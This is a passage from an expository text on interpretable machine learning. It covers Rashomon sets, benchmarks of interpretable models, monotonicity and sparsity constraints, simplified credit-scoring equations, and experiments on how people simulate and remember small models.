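If the best tree has a 10% error rate and the tolerance θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree with an error rate of at most 11%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all models in the class that belong to this set. If 5,000 of a million possible trees are in the set, the ratio is 0.5%.

A large Rashomon set probably contains some simple models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives two conditions under which it does. First, every complicated model must have a simple one close to it. For example, for every complicated model that predicts flat prices, there might be an additive model whose predictions never differ from it by more than 2,000 euros. Second, the Rashomon set must contain at least one complicated model together with every model within 2,000 euros of it. The additive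 model close to that complicated model is then in the set, and so is accurate too. If the set contains four such neighbourhoods that don't overlap, it contains at least four accurate additive models.

On this account, noise makes the set large. If two identical flats sell for different prices, no model, however complicated, can predict both correctly. According to Rudin's 2025 paper, noise makes complex models do worse on new data, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler classes, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good. To take advantage of this without measuring the set directly, Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms first. If they all perform about equally well, the set is probably large, and the harder search for a small model is more likely to succeed.

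Semenova and colleagues also examined 52 public datasets, using trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. On every dataset, larger models reduced the training error at first, but beyond some point the error barely changed, while the Rashomon ratio fell because the class of models kept growing. This is good evidence that complexity has diminishing returns within a family of models, but it doesn't show how the best small tree compares with a large ensemble.

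The argument depends most on its first condition, that every complicated model has a simple one close to it. This is plausible if "simple" means an additive model with as many bends as necessary, but a complicated price curve may have no close match among trees with five leaves. The theory therefore gives reason to expect accurate models simpler than the usual black boxes, but not necessarily models small enough for one person to hold in mind.

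Having many good models also makes interpretation harder. *Methods Overview* points out that models with similar accuracy can have different interpretations, so it is unclear which one to interpret. This matters a great deal to someone who hopes to learn from the model why borrowers default, but little to someone who only wants to know how a bank's chosen model works. Zhong and colleagues see an opportunity in having many models, because experts can choose one that agrees with their knowledge, such as one in which a certain curve never falls.

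### The evidence for a cost

Other researchers still think that simplicity usually reduces accuracy. Guidotti and colleagues write that traditional interpretable models are typically somewhat less accurate, particularly when relationships are highly non-linear or involve many features, and *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts the largest gaps in similar cases. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network for tabular data that beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets its developers tried, though on one it only matched logistic regression. Developers' tests of their own method tend to favour it, but a consistent lead suggests that the standard models failed to capture some patterns in the data.

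According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially on small datasets, but ensembles of boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on such data. Boosted trees are therefore usually a harder test for a small tabular model than a neural network like the one Hoadley's scorecard beat.

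Part of the disagreement is about what counts as simple. Rudin counts additive models and optimised trees that fit on a sheet of paper as simple, and suspects that Breiman had only linear models and CART trees in mind. Rudin agrees that linear models are often too simple. In a linear model of reoffending, for example, each year of age has to change the score by the same amount, whereas the risk falls with age and then levels off. Both sides can therefore accept that the simplest models sometimes lose accuracy, but they disagree about how much complexity is needed to recover it.

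*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, published in January 2026, compares interpretable models of different complexity on 216 real datasets from a public collection. In 137 of them the task was *regression*, which means predicting a number, and in the other 79 it was *classification*, here always into two categories. The researchers tested nine methods for regression and seven for classification. For each dataset, they trained on half of the data, used a quarter to choose settings and tested on the last quarter. They repeated this four times with different splits. The whole study took more than 700,000 training runs. Trees were limited to a depth of six to keep them readable.

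In regression, explainable boosting machines ranked highest. These are additive models that can also include terms for pairs of features. Three methods came next: symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula; an additive model built from small neural networks; and a linear model extended with powers and products of the features. Trees, nearest neighbours and plain linear models ranked lowest. The researchers found no significant difference between explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression when they compared scores instead of ranks. A short formula can thus sometimes do as well as an additive model's set of curves, though a formula that contains sines and exponentials may be easy to calculate and still hard to grasp.

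Two other results also show smaller models being less accurate. The extended linear model was more accurate than the plain one, but it had many more terms. Symbolic regression did especially well on small datasets but compared less well with other methods on large ones. To check whether it had run out of time, the researchers gave it three times as long on ten large datasets, and its accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that the penalty for complexity was probably too strict, because the formulas stayed short even when there was enough data to justify longer ones.

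In classification, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes did poorly on most datasets, but the results of the other methods overlapped heavily. Rudin's account predicts such overlap for noisy data, although the benchmark doesn't test the explanation. The researchers also tried to predict the methods' average performance on a dataset from its general properties, such as its size and how closely it follows a straight line. These properties explained 64% of the variation between datasets in regression but only 28% in classification. For a yes-or-no prediction, then, the practical way to find out whether a small model is good enough is to train one and compare.

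The benchmark results suggest that replacing an additive model with a plain linear model or a short tree often reduces accuracy noticeably in regression, but usually only slightly in classification. The benchmark includes no black boxes, so it can't show how far the best interpretable models are behind ensembles or large networks.

### Images and text

Small models are not a realistic option for images. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, so a plain linear model needs 150,528 weights, and every prediction uses nearly all of them. Keeping only a few weights doesn't help, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. If a chair moves slightly to the left, different pixels show it. Rudin accepts that sparsity makes no sense for pixels and that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning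 Models For Decision Support* (2026), which shares Rudin's view of tabular data, also makes an exception for images and natural language.

Rudin's explanation in 2025 is that these problems are not noisy. If a picture contains a chair, the correct answer is always "chair", so there is no noise to make many simple models equally good. This explanation fits images well but language less well, because the beginning of a sentence rarely determines the next word. Predicting that word is a noisy problem, yet very large neural networks still do it best. Noise alone is evidently not enough for simple models to match them. The Rashomon argument also requires that some simple model come close to the complicated one, and this condition most likely fails for language.

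Guidotti and colleagues propose to treat images and text like tables by first finding meaningful concepts in them, such as an object in a picture or the topic of a sentence. They assume that this is always possible. If it is, a short decision tree or scoring system could use the concepts, but another model, normally a neural network, would still have to recognise them in the pixels or words. A person could then follow the last few steps of a prediction but not how the concepts were recognised.

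The same is true of the method Rudin offers for images. It adds a final layer to a neural network to compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of the training pictures, such as the head or feathers of a blue jay. The network adds up the weighted similarities and chooses the bird with the most evidence. In the tests Rudin cites, such networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. A person can see which parts the network compared and how much each comparison counted, and these are real steps in the calculation. But the earlier layers, which determine how similar two heads are, are as large as before.

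## Why linear effects, one-way effects and few features help

Most models that a person can understand have at least some of four mathematical properties: additivity, linearity, monotonicity and sparsity. Each makes a model easier to understand in a different way.

### What each property saves the reader

A model that predicts a flat's price from ten yes/no features, such as whether the flat has a lift or a balcony, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. An arbitrary function can assign a different price to each, so a person would need a table of 1,024 entries to know it completely. Knowing 1,023 of the entries would not help them guess the last.

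*Additivity* means that each feature contributes its own amount, whatever the values of the others:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = c + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

With ten yes/no features, this takes 11 numbers: the price when every answer is no, and the amount that each yes adds. A reader can see how much a lift adds to the price without knowing anything else about the flat.

*Linearity* also requires each contribution to be a fixed weight times the feature's value:

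f(x₁, …, xₙ) = c + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Making an additive model linear simplifies it only when features have more than two values, because a straight line fits any two points. If each of the ten features has ten possible values, the full table has ten billion entries. An additive model needs 91 numbers, and a linear model still needs only 11. In a linear model, one number describes a feature's effect across its whole range, so an extra square metre adds as much to the prediction for a flat of 140 square metres as for one of 40.

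*Monotonicity* means that an effect never changes direction. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, define an effect that never lowers the output by the condition

if a ≤ b, then f(x₁, …, a, …, xₙ) ≤ f(x₁, …, b, …, xₙ)

where a and b are two values of one feature and the other features stay the same. For an effect that never raises the output, the second inequality points the other way. The condition must hold for every setting of the other features. The effect of the floor is therefore not monotonic if it reverses in buildings without a lift. Linear models always satisfy the condition, but a monotonic model doesn't have to be linear or even additive. The price might rise with area in every district, but three times as fast near the centre. The reader knows which way the price will move but not how far.

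*Sparsity* means that the model uses only a few of the available features. If only three of the ten yes/no features matter, any function of them fits in a table of eight entries, and a linear one takes four numbers.

Models that predict probabilities usually have only some of these properties. Logistic regression computes a linear score and converts it into a probability with an S-shaped curve. Adding one to the score raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%. A feature's effect on the probability is therefore neither linear nor additive, but it is still monotonic because the curve always rises.

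### Two corners instead of 1,024 combinations

Suppose a buyer wants to know the lowest and highest prices a model could predict for a flat with 60 to 80 square metres and two or three rooms, on floors one to five, three to six kilometres from the centre. If the predicted price never falls with area, rooms or floor and never rises with distance, the cheapest flat has 60 square metres and two rooms and is on the first floor, six kilometres out. Any other flat in the range can be reached from this one by changing one feature at a time, without ever lowering the price. By the same reasoning, the most expensive flat has 80 square metres and three rooms and is on the fifth floor, three kilometres out. The linear formula for flat prices gives 197,000 euros for the cheapest flat and 311,000 euros for the most expensive.

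The method works equally well for a model that nobody can read, provided the model is monotonic and the person knows the direction of each feature's effect. With ten yes/no features, the person then needs two evaluations instead of 1,024. If the directions of three features are unknown, the person has to try all eight combinations of those three at both corners, which takes 16 evaluations.

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, used this property to explain single predictions. If a monotonic classifier gives the same answer at both corners of a range, it must give that answer everywhere in between. Their example is a program that grades students from four marks between 0 and 10:

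score = the larger of (0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework) and the research project

A score of at least 9 earns an A. One student has 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 for homework and no research project, which gives a score of 9.5. An explanation in their sense is a minimal set of marks that guarantees the A whatever the other marks are. The algorithm finds one by testing each mark in turn:

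1. It lets the quiz mark vary from 0 to 10. At 0 the grade drops to C, so the quiz mark has to stay fixed at 10.
2. It lets the exam mark vary. At 0 the grade drops to E, so the exam mark has to stay fixed too.
3. It lets the homework mark vary. The grade is A at both ends, so homework can take any value.
4. It lets the research mark vary as well, while homework remains free. The grade is still A at both corners, so the research mark doesn't matter either.

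The explanation is that the student got an A because of full marks in the quiz and the exam. The algorithm found this with eight evaluations, two per feature, and never used the formula. Without monotonicity, it would have to check every combination of homework and research marks, which is already 121 for whole-number marks.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their method with Anchor, a program that looks for similar explanations but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. On a dataset about bankruptcy risk, Anchor ran the classifier 1,217 times, while the new method ran it 24 times. Anchor's explanation was wrong for 64% of cases in this dataset and 19% in the other, meaning that some input fitted the explanation but got a different prediction. The guaranteed explanations were about as short as Anchor's, at one or two features on average. Finding one explanation is fast, but listing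 all of them may not be, because even deciding whether there are more than about half as many explanations as features is NP-complete.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls monotonicity the most important assumption for computing such logical explanations. The assumption fits exam marks and debts much better than pixels, because a brighter pixel can make "chair" more likely in one picture and less likely in another.

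### How training programs enforce a direction

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee monotonic effects, so people who want them usually have to impose them. To make a tree monotonic in area, the training program can reject any split that would give larger flats a lower price. Later splits could still undo this by creating an expensive leaf among the small flats, so the program also caps the predictions in that branch. In an example from *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (2020), the two sides of a split start with values of 0.3 and 0.6. LightGBM, a common program for training tree ensembles, used the midpoint of 0.45 as the cap for the lower side, which is safe but stricter than necessary. The paper's methods start with a cap of 0.6 and adjust it as further splits change the values on the upper side. A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs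 of its trees, and a sum of rising functions also rises, so the ensemble is monotonic if every tree is.

The user only has to state a direction for each feature. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a page in the manual of another such program, uses the setting (1, −1) for a model whose output must rise with one feature and fall with the other. In the manual's example, the data follow an upward and a downward trend with waves on top. An ordinary ensemble reproduces the waves, while the constrained one shows only the trends. The constrained curves are much easier to read, partly because they wrongly leave out the waves, which were a real part of the simulated data.

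For neural networks, Sartor and colleagues distinguish soft and hard methods. Soft methods penalise the network during training whenever its output moves in the wrong direction. The penalties usually apply only at the training examples, so they guarantee nothing about other inputs. Hard methods build the property into the network. If no weight is negative and every unit's output rises with its input, raising a feature can never lower the final output. But many networks use units that turn negative numbers into zero, and with non-negative weights, such a network can only produce curves that get steeper or stay straight. It couldn't represent a price that rises up to 90 square metres and then levels off. The researchers proved that four layers can approximate any monotonic function if the layers alternate between units that flatten out at low values and units that do so at high values.

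Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much accuracy boosted-tree models lose under monotonicity constraints, using three programs and five datasets about loans and bankruptcies. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Constraints reduced AUC by at most 0.2% on the two largest datasets. The largest reduction, 2.9%, was on data about Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 features and had only 7,352 companies to train on. On the same data, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities changed more, rising by about 13%.

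Constraints reduce performance only slightly if their directions are right. When Koklev deliberately reversed them, the average loss of AUC in one of the programs rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. Some features have no single right direction, such as age, which often has a U-shaped effect on default. Koklev recommends leaving these unconstrained, so the constrained models were monotonic only in some features, as few as three of eight on the largest dataset. The study didn't test whether anyone understood the constrained models better. They were still ensembles, so the same limits applied to how well people could follow them.

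### What a known direction leaves open

Suppose a model predicts whether a flat will sell quickly, and its only features are whether the flat has a lift and whether it is central. If neither feature ever counts against a quick sale, six models are possible. The model could predict a quick sale for all flats, no flats, flats with a lift, central flats, flats with at least one of the two features, or only flats with both. Someone who knows only the direction of each feature's effect can't tell what the model predicts for a central flat without a lift.

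Monotonicity excludes nearly all possible functions, but the number that remain is still far too large for guessing and grows very fast with the number of features. *Divisibility properties of Dedekind numbers* (2023) notes that there are 2^(2ⁿ) yes/no functions of n yes/no features, which is about 18 billion billion for six features. *On the number of inequivalent monotone Boolean functions of 9 variables* (2023) lists 7,828,354 monotonic ones for six features. Identifying one of these with yes/no questions takes at least 23 questions in the worst case, compared with 64 for an arbitrary function. For nine features, there are about 8 × 10³⁵ monotonic functions, even if we count functions that differ only in the order of the features as the same.

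The corners have a similar limitation. When the model's predictions at the corners differ, monotonicity alone isn't enough to tell where in between the prediction changes. The buyer who learns that prices lie between 197,000 and 311,000 euros knows little about a flat in the middle of the range.

### The ranking by response function

An influential way to rank models uses only linearity and monotonicity. Hall, Ambati and Phan (2017), in *Ideas on interpreting machine learning*, who worked for the software company H2O.ai, sorted models by their *response function*, meaning the relationship between inputs and output that the model has learned:

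1. *Linear, monotonic* functions are "probably the most interpretable class of models", because one coefficient gives the direction and size of each effect.
2. *Nonlinear, monotonic* functions have no single coefficient per feature, but each effect keeps its direction. The article considers them highly interpretable and often suitable for regulated uses.
3. *Nonlinear, non-monotonic* functions are the hardest to interpret, and most machine-learning algorithms produce them.

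The ranking makes sense for lenders, who have to give reasons for rejecting an application. If a model's estimate of risk never rises with the length of a person's credit history, the bank can name a short history as a reason, because a longer one would not have raised the estimate. Lenders call such automatically generated reasons *reason codes*, and producing them requires only monotonicity.

The ranking is a misleading guide to whether a person can follow a model, because it leaves out size and interactions. A linear model with 500 features is in the top class. A four-layer monotonic network can be as complicated as any monotonic function, yet it ranks above an additive model with a single U-shaped curve, which is easy to read off a graph. Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrests is one of the easiest models to follow, but it is in the lowest class because the effect of age changes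 direction. For a woman with two prior offences, it predicts no arrest at the age of 20, an arrest at 22 and no arrest at 24.

The categories are also loosely defined. Hall and colleagues mention "linear, non-monotonic" functions, but a function that is linear in a feature can't rise in one range and fall in another. Their example is a method that joins straight segments with different slopes, so the function as a whole is nonlinear.

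### Simplifying an equation step by step

A study from August 2026 shows what happens when people remove information from a model that already has most of these properties. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with equations that multiply features raised to fitted powers. Their illustration for credit-card default is

score = c × utilisation^1.4 × months employed^−0.9 × age^−0.4

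where utilisation is the share of the credit limit in use. The score is monotonic in every feature, and its logarithm is a linear function of the features' logarithms. Doubling the utilisation multiplies the score by about 2.6, whatever the other values are. But an equation fitted to real loan data had 42 features, which is too many to take in even though nothing about the model is hidden.

The researchers derived four simpler models. The *pruned equation* drops the features with the smallest exponents. The *directional rule* also replaces each remaining exponent with 1 or −1, which turns the example into utilisation divided by the product of months employed and age. The *scorecard* replaces the feature values with yes/no conditions and gives each condition points that roughly reflect the size of its exponent: five for high utilisation, three for short employment and one for low age. Six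 points or more trigger a warning. The *tally* counts how many conditions are met, and two out of three trigger a warning. An applicant with short employment and low age therefore gets a warning from the tally but not from the scorecard, where they have only four points.

Every version keeps the direction of each effect. The table shows how losing other information affects accuracy and fidelity on four datasets. The first number in each cell is accuracy, measured by PR-AUC, which is 1 for a perfect model and equals the share of defaults or frauds for random guessing. The number in brackets is fidelity, which is 1 if the simplified model ranks all cases in the same order as the full equation and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

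| Dataset and score for guessing | Full equation | Pruned equation | Directional rule | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 (0.846) | 0.642 (0.568) | 0.329 (0.206) | 0.300 (0.196) |
| Account fraud, 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 (0.845) | 0.639 (0.831) | 0.333 (0.670) | 0.291 (0.656) |
| Credit default, 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 (0.820) | 0.381 (0.744) | 0.303 (0.375) | 0.334 (0.530) |
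| Card fraud, 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 (0.698) | 0.621 (0.614) | 0.018 (0.259) | 0.017 (0.406) |

Pruning barely reduced accuracy, although it left only six or seven of the 42 features in the loan equation. The researchers had chosen how many features to keep so that accuracy on separate validation data stayed within 0.01, so a small loss was likely. A second method, which enforced sparsity during training, kept the same features on three of the four datasets. Because the researchers had scaled all features to lie between 0.01 and 10.01, dropping exponents can change the logarithm of the score by at most 4.6 times the sum of their absolute values. If that sum is 0.1, the score can change by a factor of at most 1.6. This limit explains why the researchers dropped the smallest exponents first, but it doesn't guarantee that pruning preserves accuracy.

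Removing the sizes of the effects greatly reduced accuracy on the loan data but hardly changed it on the credit-default data. The directional rule for credit default was as accurate as the full equation, but its fidelity to the equation was only 0.744, which means the two models ranked roughly one in eight pairs of borrowers in opposite orders. A person who understands the rule therefore understands the bank's model if the bank adopts the rule, but not if it keeps using the equation.

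Lumadjeng and colleagues could often predict this loss of fidelity from the fitted exponents and the training data, without testing the rule. They calculated the correlation ρ between the logarithms of the two scores and converted it with the formula

fidelity = (2/π) × arcsin ρ

For credit default, this gave 0.731, close to the observed 0.744. The prediction was often far off for account fraud, where many cases had tied scores.

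Of the simplifications, yes/no conditions reduced predictive performance the most, but this result is weak evidence about scorecards in general. The researchers split every feature at its median to isolate the effect of losing the exact values, whereas programs such as RiskSLIM choose a scorecard's points to fit the data. The features in the card-fraud data were also anonymous statistical combinations of variables, which no reader could interpret anyway.

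Simplification can also mislead readers about which features matter most. In one of the account-fraud equations, the exponent was 0.56 for the number of accounts sharing an internet address and 0.01 for an indicator of the user's sex. The tally gave them equal weight and raised a warning only if all four of its conditions held, including the one about sex.

The researchers then showed the simplified models for loans and account fraud to 36 people. On average, they rated the directional rule, scorecard and tally as easier to understand than the pruned equation. The 14 respondents with a background in finance or risk chose the directional rule in 57% of cases and one of the two point systems in 29%. The 20 AI researchers chose a point system in 72% of cases and the directional rule in 18%. The respondents did not see how accurate the models were, and the study measured their stated preferences,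 not their decisions.

Between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction, even for the pruned equation. But this question tested only direction, which all the versions keep, so the answers don't show whether people understood anything more. The directional rule may also have seemed easier than it is. Respondents read a sentence that predicted default when certain features were high and others low. The sentence doesn't explain what happens if only four of the seven conditions hold, in which case a person has to multiply and divide the actual values. The tally is less accurate, but anyone can apply it exactly as written.

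### Which properties a reader can do without

Linearity is the easiest of the three constraints to give up. If the model is additive, a person can replace each weight with a graph and still read one feature at a time. Monotonicity is also optional in an additive model, because a U-shaped graph is almost as easy to read as a rising one. Monotonicity matters more in large ensembles and neural networks, where the direction of an effect may be all a reader can know for certain.

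Giving up additivity is riskier, but some relationships require it. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (Kacprzyk and van der Schaar, 2024) fitted additive models to data generated from physics equations. For the distance between two points, a plain additive model explained only 23% of the variation. Adding terms for pairs of features raised this to 97%, close to the 99% of boosted trees. For a formula about radiated energy, the figures were 44%, 84% and 99%. But pair terms make a model harder to read, because the same feature appears in several heatmaps that a person has to consider together.

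Kacprzyk and van der Schaar propose a different restriction: features may interact, but each one may appear only once in the formula. One of their examples predicts the temperature of water after heating, from the energy supplied, the mass and the starting temperature. A plain additive model explained 76% of the variation and one with pair terms 88%, while the following formula explained 99.9%:

temperature = s₁(energy / mass + s₂(starting temperature))

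Here s₁ and s₂ are curves that a person reads off a graph. The curve s₁ rises, stays flat while the ice melts, rises again, stays flat while the water boils, and rises once more, while s₂ is close to a straight line. All three features interact, but the reader combines only two quantities at a time, and "energy per gram" is a familiar concept that can serve as a single chunk. This keeps the reader within Halford's limit on the number of variables people can relate at once. The restriction also keeps formulas short. Under the researchers' counting method, a formula with n features has at most 4n − 2 symbols, compared with 3n − 1 for an additive model.

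Kacprzyk and van der Schaar found that 86 of 100 equations in a physics collection can be written in this form. But physical laws are unusually tidy, and data on house prices or loan defaults may not fit such formulas as well. They also didn't test the formulas on readers, and they acknowledge that nesting many curves inside one another could make a formula much harder to analyse.

Sparsity is the hardest property to give up if a reader wants to grasp the whole model. The 42-feature loan equation has the other three properties, at least on a logarithmic scale, but is still too long to keep in mind. With few enough features, a reader needs none of the other properties. Any function of three yes/no features fits in a table of eight entries, which a person can memorize. With six features the table has 64 entries, and most readers would again need a regularity such as additivity to make sense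 of it.

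## Experiments on people who work through small models

Counting the steps in a model shows how much work a prediction takes, but not whether people do the work correctly or what they learn from it. Several research groups have tested both by giving people models small enough to fit on a screen. Nearly all used forward simulation, and many also asked about changes to the input. Some used full counterfactual simulation, where the person finds a change that affects the answer. Others used an easier version, where the researchers choose the change and the person only says whether it affects the answer.

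### Calculating a prediction by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, 1,000 people recruited online each worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The data were artificial, with features named by letters, so nobody could guess the answers from knowledge of the subject. The tree appeared as a diagram. For the logistic regression, people filled in a worksheet by multiplying up to five features by their weights, adding the results and converting the total into a probability. The neural network had three units per hidden layer, and people filled in a similar worksheet for each unit. They then had to predict the model's output if one feature changed slightly. For the two worksheet models, they could see their earlier calculations but got no blank worksheet for new ones.

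All answers were yes or no, so someone who guessed would be right half the time on each question and a quarter of the time on both. The table shows how many people answered correctly, out of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
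| Small neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did significantly better with trees than with logistic regression or the neural network. On the original input, the difference between those last two could have been due to chance.

These scores overstate how many people calculated correctly. If everyone who failed to work out the answer guessed, a score of 60% means that only about 20% worked it out, because half of the other 80% would be right by luck. The same reasoning gives about 27% for logistic regression and 54% for trees. By this rough estimate, most people couldn't follow a linear model with five features or fewer, although each step was simple arithmetic. The worksheet may have contributed to the errors. In its last step, people had to calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer yes if the result was at least 0.5. The result is at least 0.5 whenever the total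 is zero or more, so they could have skipped the formula, but this shortcut wasn't on the worksheet.

To compare models of different types, the researchers proposed the *runtime operation count*, the number of arithmetic and true-or-false operations that a program performs to make one prediction. In a tree, each question takes three operations: the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and compares the value with the cut-off. The leaf takes two more. An input that reaches its leaf after five questions therefore takes 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 operations, and one that reaches its leaf after ten takes 32. The count excludes branches that the input doesn't pass through.

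People took longer on models that required more operations, but their accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations only for trees. They consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which led the researchers to suggest that people struggle with models of more than 100 operations. This is weak evidence for a limit at that number, because only neural networks were that large. A tree would need 33 questions in a row to pass 100 operations, and the researchers left out other models of this size because they might not have fitted on the screen. People may have failed because of the number of operations or because of something specific to networks, such as intermediate results that don't stand for anything.

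Even so, the experiment shows that simple estimates of how long the work takes are too low. The multiplications in one of these networks would take less than five minutes at ten seconds each, but in some cases people needed more than half an hour. The researchers had also planned to include models with ten features, but dropped them after a pilot study because people took too long.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the size of a single type of model. They hand-wrote rule sets that recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. A rule set has no order, so a person scans it for the rule that fits. The sets had two, five or ten lines. Each extra line added about one second to response time, and people with longer sets didn't make more mistakes. But the researchers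 had asked participants to put accuracy before speed, and had excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left only 367 of 900 people. The result therefore applies to people who were already good at the task.

New concepts slowed people down more than extra lines did. Some rule sets repeated combinations of conditions, and each additional repeated combination added about six seconds. The researchers expected naming a combination to help, as a chunk helps memory, but people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when it had a name than when the rules spelled it out each time. One likely reason is that they had to find the definition and then return to the rule. The names might also have helped only after long practice, as with Miller's recoded digits, and nobody in this experiment had that practice.

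### Saying what a change would do

In the alien experiments, questions about a change were the hardest. Participants saw a recommendation and had to say whether altering one condition would change whether it was correct. This took them roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than making a recommendation themselves, and they made more mistakes. Lage and colleagues suggest that people first worked out the original answer and then reasoned about the change.

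The people who calculated by hand did about as well on the changed input as on the original if the model was a tree or a logistic regression. They also spent much less time on it, so they probably didn't repeat the whole calculation. In a linear model, they could just update the total. If the total is 0.4 and a feature with a weight of 0.2 falls by four, the total drops by 0.8 and the answer changes from yes to no. The neural network has no such shortcut, because the change passes through several units, some of which may turn it into zero. With the network, people did slightly better than chance on the original input but no better than chance on the changed one. They could sometimes complete the calculation without learning how the network would respond to a small change. The missing worksheet probably made this gap larger, since people needed it most for the network.

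People find it even harder to work out which change to an input would change a model's answer. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people had to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six features. They saw a small decision tree, a linear model or a mixture of both in place of the network, and these gave the same answer as the network in 90% of cases. In the second half of the study, they had to change one feature so that the network's answer changed. On the wine data, people who had seen the linear model's weights succeeded in 44% of attempts, and people who had seen the decision tree's rules succeeded in 27%. On the mushroom data, the type of explanation made no significant difference.

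The researchers had earlier asked 24 students to think aloud during the same tasks. Some students who saw weights worked backwards. One had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for the mushroom's height, so the height had to fall by a little more than three to bring the total below zero. Others relied on a rough sense of which features mattered most. Students who saw a tree usually moved a feature past the cut-off in the first question or the last one on their path. Some repeated a change that had worked before, which is quick but often wrong. The researchers also fitted a computer model of human reasoning to the answers in the main study, and estimated that about 43% of the attempts with rules used this kind of repetition, though they did not observe these strategies directly.

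The success rates probably understate how well people understood the explanations. The tree only imitated the network, and its cut-offs weren't exactly where the network changed its answer. Someone who moved the alcohol content just past the tree's cut-off may have understood the tree perfectly and still failed. Larger changes succeeded more often in the fitted model, which supports this interpretation.

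### Remembering a model

Someone who understands a model as a whole should be able to use it without looking at it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested this by hiding the explanation on some trials. When the explanation was a decision tree, people correctly predicted the network's answer in 79% of mushroom cases and 75% of wine cases with the tree visible, and in 64% of both with it hidden. When the explanation was a set of weights, hiding it made no significant difference.

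The students' comments suggest that one reason is that partial forgetting does more harm with a tree than with weights. To use a tree from memory, a person has to recall each feature and its cut-off in turn, and one mistake can lead to the wrong branch. One student, for example, compared a value with 0.56 when the correct cut-off was 0.72. With weights, some students remembered only that a large width counted towards one type and a large height towards the other, and they combined these impressions without multiplying.

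The researchers conclude that weights are easier to internalise. But participants may have lost little when the weights disappeared because they had made little use of them. On the mushroom data, participants predicted only 66% of the network's answers correctly with the weights in view, whereas applying the linear model exactly would have given about 90%. Limited use of the weights could also explain why complexity had no significant effect. The linear models had three or six non-zero weights, and a person who considers only the two or three largest will do much the same with both. The trees differed little in size, with a depth of two or three.

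People can remember a tree almost perfectly under better conditions. In *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026), 186 people played soldiers at a checkpoint and decided whether approaching vehicles were hostile. The decision depended on three yes/no features: whether the driver was alone, whether the vehicle slowed down and whether there were other signs of a threat. One group used a sparse tree that stopped as soon as the answer was certain. Another used a complete tree with eight leaves, which always checked all three features. The third used a table that listed the risk for each of the eight combinations, with a risk above 50% meaning the vehicle was hostile. All three models gave the same answers.

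People practised until they had classified each combination correctly five times in a row, which took at least 40 trials. About 15 minutes later, they had to reproduce the model in a surprise test.

| Model | Median trials to learn | Average error rate | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse tree | 47 | 10.1% | 93.5% |
| Complete tree | 52.5 | 12.6% | 79.0% |
| Risk table | 50.5 | 13.1% | 48.4% |

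The sparse tree had a small advantage in learning and errors and a much larger one in recall. People probably remembered it so much better than the trees for wine and mushrooms because its questions had no numerical cut-offs to confuse and because they got feedback after every decision. Even a very small model can be hard to remember, as fewer than half of the people who had just practised with the table's eight entries could reproduce all the answers.

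All three models classify a vehicle as hostile if the driver is alone and at least one of the other two signs is present. Some participants found this rule themselves, which turned eight cases into a single chunk. Eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the table reported using it, compared with only one user of the sparse tree. How much a person has to remember therefore depends on how the model is laid out and on whether the person notices a pattern in it, even when the answers are identical.

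### Trees against weights

The studies disagree about whether trees or weights are easier to understand. Trees were clearly better when people had to calculate by hand. With the wine and mushroom data, the better format depended on the dataset and the task. People predicted better with the mushroom tree than with the mushroom weights, but on the wine data they did better with weights when they had to work from memory or find a change. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite earlier studies that also disagree. In one, rules helped people predict more precisely and with less effort, and in another, weights helped people more than rules did.

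Differences between the tasks explain part of the conflict. Following a tree only requires comparing numbers, while using weights requires multiplication and addition. This favours trees when the model is on screen and the task is to work out one prediction, and weights had no significant advantage there in either study. Weights had an advantage when people had to remember the model or find a change, where even a rough idea of each feature's direction and importance helps.

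The results also depended on the data. The relationships in the wine data were closer to linear, so a few weights could summarise them well, while the mushroom data had more of the abrupt changes that a tree captures easily. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. These results do not support a general ranking of the two types of model.

### Seeing the weights of a price model

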